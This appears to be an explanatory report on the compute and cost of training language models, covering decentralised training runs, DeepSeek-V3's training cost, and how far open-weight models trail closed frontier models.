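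Memory is another obstacle. For each parameter, training has to store the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps. At four bytes per number, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes, but the largest gaming cards have 32. Leela Zero's volunteers only had to run a network, which fitted on one card.

If one machine fails in the middle of a training step, the others also have to wait. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 GPUs, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta controlled all of those machines, whereas volunteers switch theirs off without warning.

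### Exchanging less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, has machines exchange data less often. Every machine starts from the same parameters and trains alone for a fixed number of "inner" steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The machines average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again. DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 inner steps, which cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of performance. In the example above, the machine would alternate between computing for about three hours and sending for three hours.

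Compression does the rest. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the volume to a quarter. Later methods also leave most of the numbers out. SparseLoCo, which the Covenant-72B run used, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 parameters ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

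That is 146 times less than 32 bits. The machine keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so it eventually sends changes that are small but persistent.

Training this way is less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging doesn't fully correct the drift. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one machine to eight under DiLoCo is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a single cluster for the same result, though this is a long extrapolation from eight machines. Leela Zero had no such penalty, because twice as many volunteers played twice as many games.

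### The largest runs

The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives the compute of each run for which both numbers are public.

| Run and organiser | Date | Parameters × tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | December 2024 | 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion × 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants' machines |
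| Node0, Pluralis | September 2025 | 7.5 billion × 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis | May 2026 | 8.6 billion × 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines and Pluralis' own |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. Its machines alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for about eight. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI for the compute, along with about two dozen individuals. The individuals probably rented machines rather than training at home. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that people could at first contribute only by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's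 own platform, so they were in effect giving money.

The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, scored only 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. Both scores come from *Covenant-72B* by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who tested their own model and its rivals with the same procedure.

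Nous Research raised hopes that volunteers could train a language model on their home computers, as they had trained Leela Zero. In August 2024, Willison (2024) wrote that DisTrO, the company's method for reducing traffic between machines, could let thousands of home users contribute their GPUs if it worked as advertised. The company then built Psyche, a network for training over the internet, and used it to train Consilience. This took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored lower on all seven of their tests and no better than guessing on MMLU. They describe Consilience as still in training, and its data also differed, so the scores are weak evidence about how well Psyche works. Nous has since used Psyche to refine an existing 36-billion-parameter model into Hermes 4.3. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*,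 the machines used for that work were in "data centers" rather than homes.

#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used the most compute of these runs, one and a half times as much as GPT-3. Anyone could join without approval, so the organisers used a program called Gauntlet to reject useless or dishonest work. Gauntlet applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the loss falls on a small sample of text. If the update helps more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant, the participant probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Participants earn rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. On average, 24 participants were submitting updates at any time, and Gauntlet accepted updates from 17 of them. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

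The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6%, but did worse on five of the other six tests. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in 2023 with about 1.8 times as much compute and older data. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet on performance. It does show that training over the internet produced a usable model of the kind a large company had released almost three years earlier.

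The reported traffic figures appear inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues say that participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But at 0.22 bits per parameter, one update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download up to 19 from the others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The figures would fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, or if the unit was megabytes. Either way, each participant would have needed a connection of about 4 gigabits per second, which few homes have.

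The published settings give a rough estimate of the cost. With 17 participants and 21 minutes a round, the run took about 80 days and 260,000 GPU-hours on B200s. Vergnes paid about $2.90 per GPU-hour to train the $998 model on B200s. At that price, the accepted work would have cost about $760,000 and all the submitted work about $1.1 million.

The rival company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record. It announced in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, and it has promised to train the model again in public and then release the weights. The claim for Covenant-72B is better supported, because outsiders can't test 0G Labs' model without its weights, and a parameter count alone doesn't show how much training took place.

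### Runs on home computers

A participant in Covenant-72B needed hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Pluralis, an Australian-founded research company, has tried to include people with gaming graphics cards by splitting the model among contributors. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor held one of seven consecutive groups of layers. A coordinating machine sent text to a contributor with the first group, passed the output to one with the second, and so on through the seventh. It then worked back through the same machines to compute the gradients. If a machine failed, the coordinator chose another with the same layers.

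When a model's layers are split across machines, the machines mainly exchange activations, the intermediate results that one group of layers passes to the next. The activations for a sequence of 4,096 tokens total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the layers so that their outputs vary in far fewer dimensions than usual, which cuts this traffic about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their parameters consistent, so every 20 steps they average a small random part of them in the background. Splitting suits large models because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the computation, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

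Avraham and colleagues report that the run reached 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre and that its loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. This is a good result given that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. They also say that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained the model. But on 19 May 2026, the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. That 8% was about 2,300 trillion FLOP per second at peak, equivalent to little more than two H100s. At that moment, the volunteers were helping more by testing the system than by supplying compute, though the shares may have differed on other days.

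Taking part was also harder than in Leela Zero. Pluralis set the minimum connection speed at 200 megabits per second, over three times the typical home upload speed, because averaging failed too often on slower connections in its tests. A newcomer with an outdated copy of its layers spent 500 steps, or about seven hours at the run's usual speed, catching up before its updates counted, whereas a Leela Zero volunteer could contribute a useful game within the hour. Only Pluralis' machines did the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled it for everyone.

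Pluralis' earlier Node0 run relied more visibly on volunteers. Pluralis says it combined more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, but its total compute was only a little more than that of KataGo's 19-day run on 28 V100s. Pluralis' latest run, from September 2026, is also small. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes it as a test of new software on a 13-billion-parameter model. It used 62 billion training tokens, and its total compute was about a hundredth of Covenant-72B's.

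### Reinforcement learning is closer to Leela Zero

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, for example in mathematics, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, just as most of AlphaGo Zero's went into generating self-play games. The machines that generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients.

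*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this division to train a 32-billion-parameter model with an open network of contributors. Remote machines generated the attempts and sent them to a central trainer, which updated the model and sent it out again. The attempts could come from a version a few steps out of date, much as Go programs could learn from games played by slightly older networks. By Epoch AI's count, there were more than 800 remote machines, and they did four times as much computation as the trainer. The trainer discarded sets of attempts that had all scored the same, because they were no use for training, which shifted even more of the work to the contributors.

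The attempts are text, so uploading them is easy even from home. Downloading the model is harder because, at two bytes per parameter, its 32 billion parameters take 64 gigabytes, over 300 times the size of Leela Zero's largest network. Each new version would take 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second, and the model would not fit in a single gaming card's memory without further compression.

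A larger difference from Go is that Leela Zero's volunteers started from random play, while INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model whose developers had already paid for the pretraining. Contributors can therefore help improve a model this way once someone else has trained it. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a conventional cluster.

### How far behind the frontier

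At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. It found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, though Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

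The recent runs don't support that projection. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 15 months later, or about fivefold growth a year, the same rate as for frontier models. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but the 20-fold rate includes years when the projects were so small that one well-funded group could multiply the record for compute.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to stop these projects, because INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to reduce traffic. Combining several of them might allow runs with more than 64 times as much compute. Epoch AI is less confident that anyone can gather the machines. It estimates that the largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the computing power of the largest data centres. That estimate is probably ten times too high. In a full round of Covenant-72B,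 20 participants processed 236 million tokens in about 21 minutes, which comes to 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or nearly 1/4,000 of the computing power of the largest data centres.

Such networks could grow much larger if they drew as much support as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, 30 times the lower figure for Templar's speed. In 100 days at that speed, it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4's training took. Its simulations ran independently of one another, like Leela Zero's games, whereas computers training a language model would lose part of that speed because they have to communicate. Folding@home also reached its peak during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made its cause unusually attractive to volunteers.

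Epoch AI also makes a comparison with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a frontier run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. But paying people removes much of the advantage of using their computers. The owner of eight B200s has little reason to accept less than the market rent, and an organiser who pays that much could instead hire a cluster and avoid the losses from slow connections.

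Owners of idle hardware give up nothing by lending it for decentralised training. The world has about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest single site holds less than 2% of them, so even a small idle fraction would be a large resource. Nobody knows how much of this hardware is free for months at a time. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects could grow quickly for another three to six years but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Frontier companies have no reason to help decentralised projects, since they can build data centres that do the same work more efficiently.

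## DeepSeek-V3 and later open models: what it costs to catch up with the frontier

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose final training run cost $5.576 million at GPU rental prices. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released six or seven months earlier. DeepSeek trained it on an ordinary data-centre cluster. The cost of that run is well documented, but it is a poor guide to the cost of keeping pace with the frontier, because it excludes the research that came before the run and because frontier models have improved a lot since.

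### Checking the price of the run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the run into three stages. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

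The cluster had 2,048 GPUs, so the whole run would have taken about 57 days. The hourly price is an assumption, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour for such chips, which would put the run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The size of the model provides a check on the hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

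6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over the pretraining hours, this comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the figures with general formulas for training cost and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per operation.

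*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but outsiders have to rely on the company's figures for training tokens and GPU hours. The checks show that the claimed cost doesn't require implausible efficiency, though they can't prove that either figure is true.

### What made the run cheap

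The closest comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training compute | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undisclosed | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30.84 million (H100) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.788 million (H800) |

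Training V3 took less than a tenth of Llama's compute and about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Meta and DeepSeek each used roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, so almost all of the difference between Llama and V3 comes from the number of active parameters. Llama is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process each token, while V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them.

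For each token, a small router scores every subnetwork, or expert, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of shared experts that process every token. V3 can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters while using only as much compute per token as a 37-billion-parameter model.

This works well only if the tokens are spread evenly. A router can send most of them to a few experts, leaving the others untrained and the GPUs that hold them idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided the penalty by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the number goes down slightly if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. The number affects which experts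 the router picks, but not how their outputs are weighted.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The shorter numbers take half the memory and half the time to move, and the chip can multiply them faster. They are less precise, so DeepSeek kept the sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, nobody had previously shown that this works for a model this large.

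A third problem was the time spent moving data between machines. The experts are on different machines, so each token's data have to travel to its experts and back in many layers. The H800, which Nvidia made for China under American export rules, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek avoided most of the waiting with a schedule called DualPipe, in which GPUs compute on one portion of the text while the data for another portion are in transit.

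The elevenfold difference in GPU-hours came from DeepSeek needing fewer operations, rather than from the last two techniques. Meta's 30.84 million hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP work out at about 340 trillion useful operations per second for each GPU, the same speed as DeepSeek's. Meta reached that speed with 16-bit arithmetic, a dense model and better-connected chips. DeepSeek's engineering therefore seems to have made up for slower links and the extra traffic of a mixture of experts, without getting more work out of each GPU-hour than Meta did.

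*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus-70B, a dense model from Swiss public institutions, at about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. By the usual rule, its pretraining took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as V3's, although it has only about a tenth as many total parameters.

One of V3's smaller changes was to train the model to predict tokens beyond the next one, much as KataGo learned to predict the opponent's reply as well as its own move. DeepSeek found that predicting the extra tokens improved the model's scores.

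### How V3 compared with the leading models

A lower compute figure counts as a saving only if the models are equally good. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat every other open-weight model, including Llama 3.1 405B, on broad knowledge, mathematics and competitive programming. Overall, it was roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored lower than both on factual knowledge in English but higher in Chinese, and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering. There is some reason to be suspicious of a developer's tests of its own model, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

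DeepSeek-V3 matched or passed Llama five months later with about one eleventh of the compute. Its compute is harder to compare with GPT-4o's, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI uses a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, which is 3 to 15 times V3's compute.

GPT-4 is the easiest target of the three. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. The May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built by further training V3 in reasoning, scores 142. Epoch AI puts R1's total compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's. Some of the gain came from the reasoning training rather than from V3 itself, but by 2025 a developer could clearly exceed GPT-4's level with much less compute than GPT-4 used.

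By the time V3 appeared, though, GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek claimed the best results in mathematics only among models that don't reason this way, although V3 did beat o1-preview on one test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, to compare how long open models took to catch up with closed ones. Llama 3 405B reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out, while R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed o1-preview by four months.

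### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek says its figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In ablation experiments, researchers remove one component at a time, as Wu did with KataGo. The figure also omits salaries, data collection and the purchase of the cluster. Assuming a round $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $82 million.

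Post-training accounts for only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of a model in the R1 series. Training that model must have taken far more than 5,000 hours, so the total apparently omits its cost too.

The ratios that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier projects give a first estimate of DeepSeek's costs beyond the final training run. If the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, that compute cost $6.7 million to $22 million, or about $12 million at their median ratio of 2.2. If staff made up 29–49% of the full cost, the project cost $17–24 million at that median. These staff percentages may not fit DeepSeek, because they come from OpenAI, Meta and Google, where pay is high and much of it is in company stock. For comparison, Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware alone cost $90 million over its whole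 development.

OpenAI's reported spending suggests a much larger multiple. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus an amount for research that its accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the research came to $2 billion that year, for a total of $5 billion on research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced in roughly the following year cost about $500 million. The largest was GPT-4.5's, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

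If DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run was also about a tenth of its R&D compute, the total would have cost about $58 million. This is nearly five times the estimate based on Cottier and colleagues' median, because their ratio covers the work on a particular model, while Epoch AI's covers everything a company does with its research chips, including models it never releases and ideas for models two years away. A developer that wants to match a fixed level of capability once needs something like the smaller amount, but one that intends to keep pace with the frontier also has to pay for research on future models.

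### How much experimentation a follower can skip

A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, because the leader has already found out what works. Researchers publish papers, ideas spread by rumour, and just knowing that something is possible saves effort. Denain and Wu tested this using the R&D compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's.

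| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. Even MiniMax's share is uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose training run Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share drops to 12.2%. That figure is too low, since the total still includes research on those models, but it shows how much the share depends on a single guess. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

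Both followers still spent between four and eight dollars on R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. At their ratios, DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost $25–45 million. If OpenAI's ratio is the upper limit and staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, developing V3 would have cost between $35 million and $115 million in total. The range is wide because DeepSeek has not published its own ratio, but even the lower end is six times the widely quoted price.

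The followers clearly saved money by working at a smaller scale. Z.ai's R&D compute cost less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, although Z.ai's figure omits hardware that it owns. GLM-4.6, which Z.ai released in September 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini of January 2025 and six points below the larger o3. That puts Z.ai perhaps eight months behind a mid-range OpenAI product. Z.ai seems to have run about as many experiments per dollar of training as OpenAI, with much smaller budgets for both experiments and training.

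A follower can lower its costs further by training on a stronger model's answers instead of discovering good answers through its own reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

### Open-weight models in 2026

DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and that a smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has increased the size of its models faster, from the trillion parameters reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 (July 2026).

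The last column below shows what pretraining would cost if every developer got as much computation from each GPU-hour as DeepSeek did with V3 and paid the same $2 for it.

| Model | Released | Active parameters × tokens | Pretraining compute | Cost at V3's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.8 million |
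| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion × 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $16 million |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion × 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $16–33 million |

The row for Kimi K3 is partly a guess, because the model summary in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists the number of layers, experts and active parameters but not the number of training tokens. The range assumes that Moonshot AI used at least as much text as it did for K2 and no more than DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. At the upper end, K3's pretraining would have taken as much compute as GPT-4's entire training run.

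V4-Flash is the more compute-efficient way to match an older level of performance. Before post-training, it beats its predecessor V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks, with three fifths of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for V3.2. When allowed to reason at length, it is about as good at reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading closed models from late 2025. It is weaker than V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require acting over many steps. DeepSeek trained both V4 models with Muon, the optimiser that came out of the GPT-2 speedrun.

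None of these developers was trying to make training as cheap as possible. Under a 2022 rule, a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, and V4-Flash on nearly 2,500. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that this ratio has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Training a small model for longer costs more at first, but the model is then cheaper to run, so a company with many users soon recovers the extra cost.

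#### The cost of reinforcement learning

The table covers only pretraining, and the compute used in later stages is much harder to estimate. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Parameter and token counts don't show how much compute this took.

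MiniMax-M1 is one of the few models with a published figure. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, its reinforcement learning ran for three weeks on 512 H800s:

512 GPUs × 21 days × 24 hours = 258,048 GPU-hours, or about $530,000

That is a tenth of the time V3's pretraining took. But M1 is a 2025 model, and developers may have scaled up this stage a lot since then. Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

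Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends most of its time generating text, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, an operation costs two to seven times as much as in pretraining. DeepSeek has an advantage here, because V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did when working with a million tokens of text. If reinforcement learning had still doubled the cost of training V4-Pro, the total would have been about $31 million, excluding experiments and staff.

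### The cost of the frontier keeps rising

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, such a run would cost about $190 million in December 2024, $690 million in June 2026 and $1 billion by the start of 2027.

A fair comparison with these amortised figures requires roughly halving V3's rental price. On that basis, V3 cost about one seventieth of what the trend implies for a frontier run at the time. Pretraining V4-Pro cost about one ninetieth of the implied frontier cost at its own time, even though DeepSeek had tripled its compute. The company's spending on final runs therefore seems to have grown a little more slowly than the frontier's.

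The trend is based on models released up to 2023, but the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 is close to it. Training on 60,000 H100s for 120 days, near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the model, would take 173 million GPU-hours and cost about $350 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The trend implies roughly $440 million at rental prices for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 60 times as many GPU-hours as V3, which came out two months earlier.

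Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more out of post-training. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the size of the final runs alone would have been a misleading guide to the cost of frontier development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, though this includes the cost of serving its users.

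#### Compute and capability

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. That is about 50 times the pretraining compute of V4-Pro and 150 times that of V3. Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative, and Grok 4 is also an unusual model to use for comparison.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
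|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148.2 |

Each score has an uncertainty of several points, so the four models are hard to tell apart. If the estimates are right, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months on about a ninetieth of the compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had done as well with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, which suggests that xAI used far more than that level required and that GPT-5 is the fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about one eleventh of the compute, about the same ratio as between V3 and Llama 3.1.

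OpenAI can also train small models efficiently. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, fewer than V3, and scored 141, close to R1. A leading lab that uses the same efficient methods as its followers can apply them on a far larger cluster.

Nobody outside the companies can extend the comparison to 2026. Epoch AI's table gives scores but no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading closed models of that spring. Their final training runs may have been ten or a hundred times as large as those of the best open-weight models.

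### How many months behind

The time open models take to catch up is easier to measure than the cost. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, it updated its estimate to an average of four months since January 2026. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models in reasoning by three to six months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

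More specialised tests show longer delays. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyberattack ability because that is how long defenders have before such abilities become available without the same safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, and that the best of them, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October.

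The later tests measure different skills, so these numbers don't show that the gap is widening. They do suggest that the three- and four-month figures understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks, which developers can prepare for, with private ones, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling the four-month figure from May 2026 would give about eight months, slightly more than the specialised tests found.

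A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. It measures how long ago a closed model first reached the level that open-weight models have now, so it doesn't change when a closed model jumps ahead. In May 2026, the four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponded to eight points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 at 51 points on yaroslavvb's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

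The cyber test results of Kimi K3, the most expensive open-weight model in the table above, give an idea of what such a gap means in practice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits for a web browser's code engine, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. In a simulated multi-stage attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times.

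## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the cost of matching a language model

A developer who wants to match a language model can save money by waiting, because chips get cheaper and better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Researchers disagree about how fast the compute requirement falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from 3x to 60x a year. The cost of matching a $100 million training run would take more than three years to fall to $1 million at the low end of that range, and one year at the high end.

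### From a yearly rate to a date

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and a smaller developer can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If algorithmic progress divides the compute requirement by g each year, and hardware delivers h times as many operations per dollar, then:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(g × h)

The table assumes that hardware improves 1.4x a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Combined fall in cost per year | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
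|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4x | 13.7 |
| 3x | 4.2x | 3.2 |
| 6x | 8.4x | 2.2 |
| 16x | 22.4x | 1.5 |
| 60x | 84x | 1.0 |

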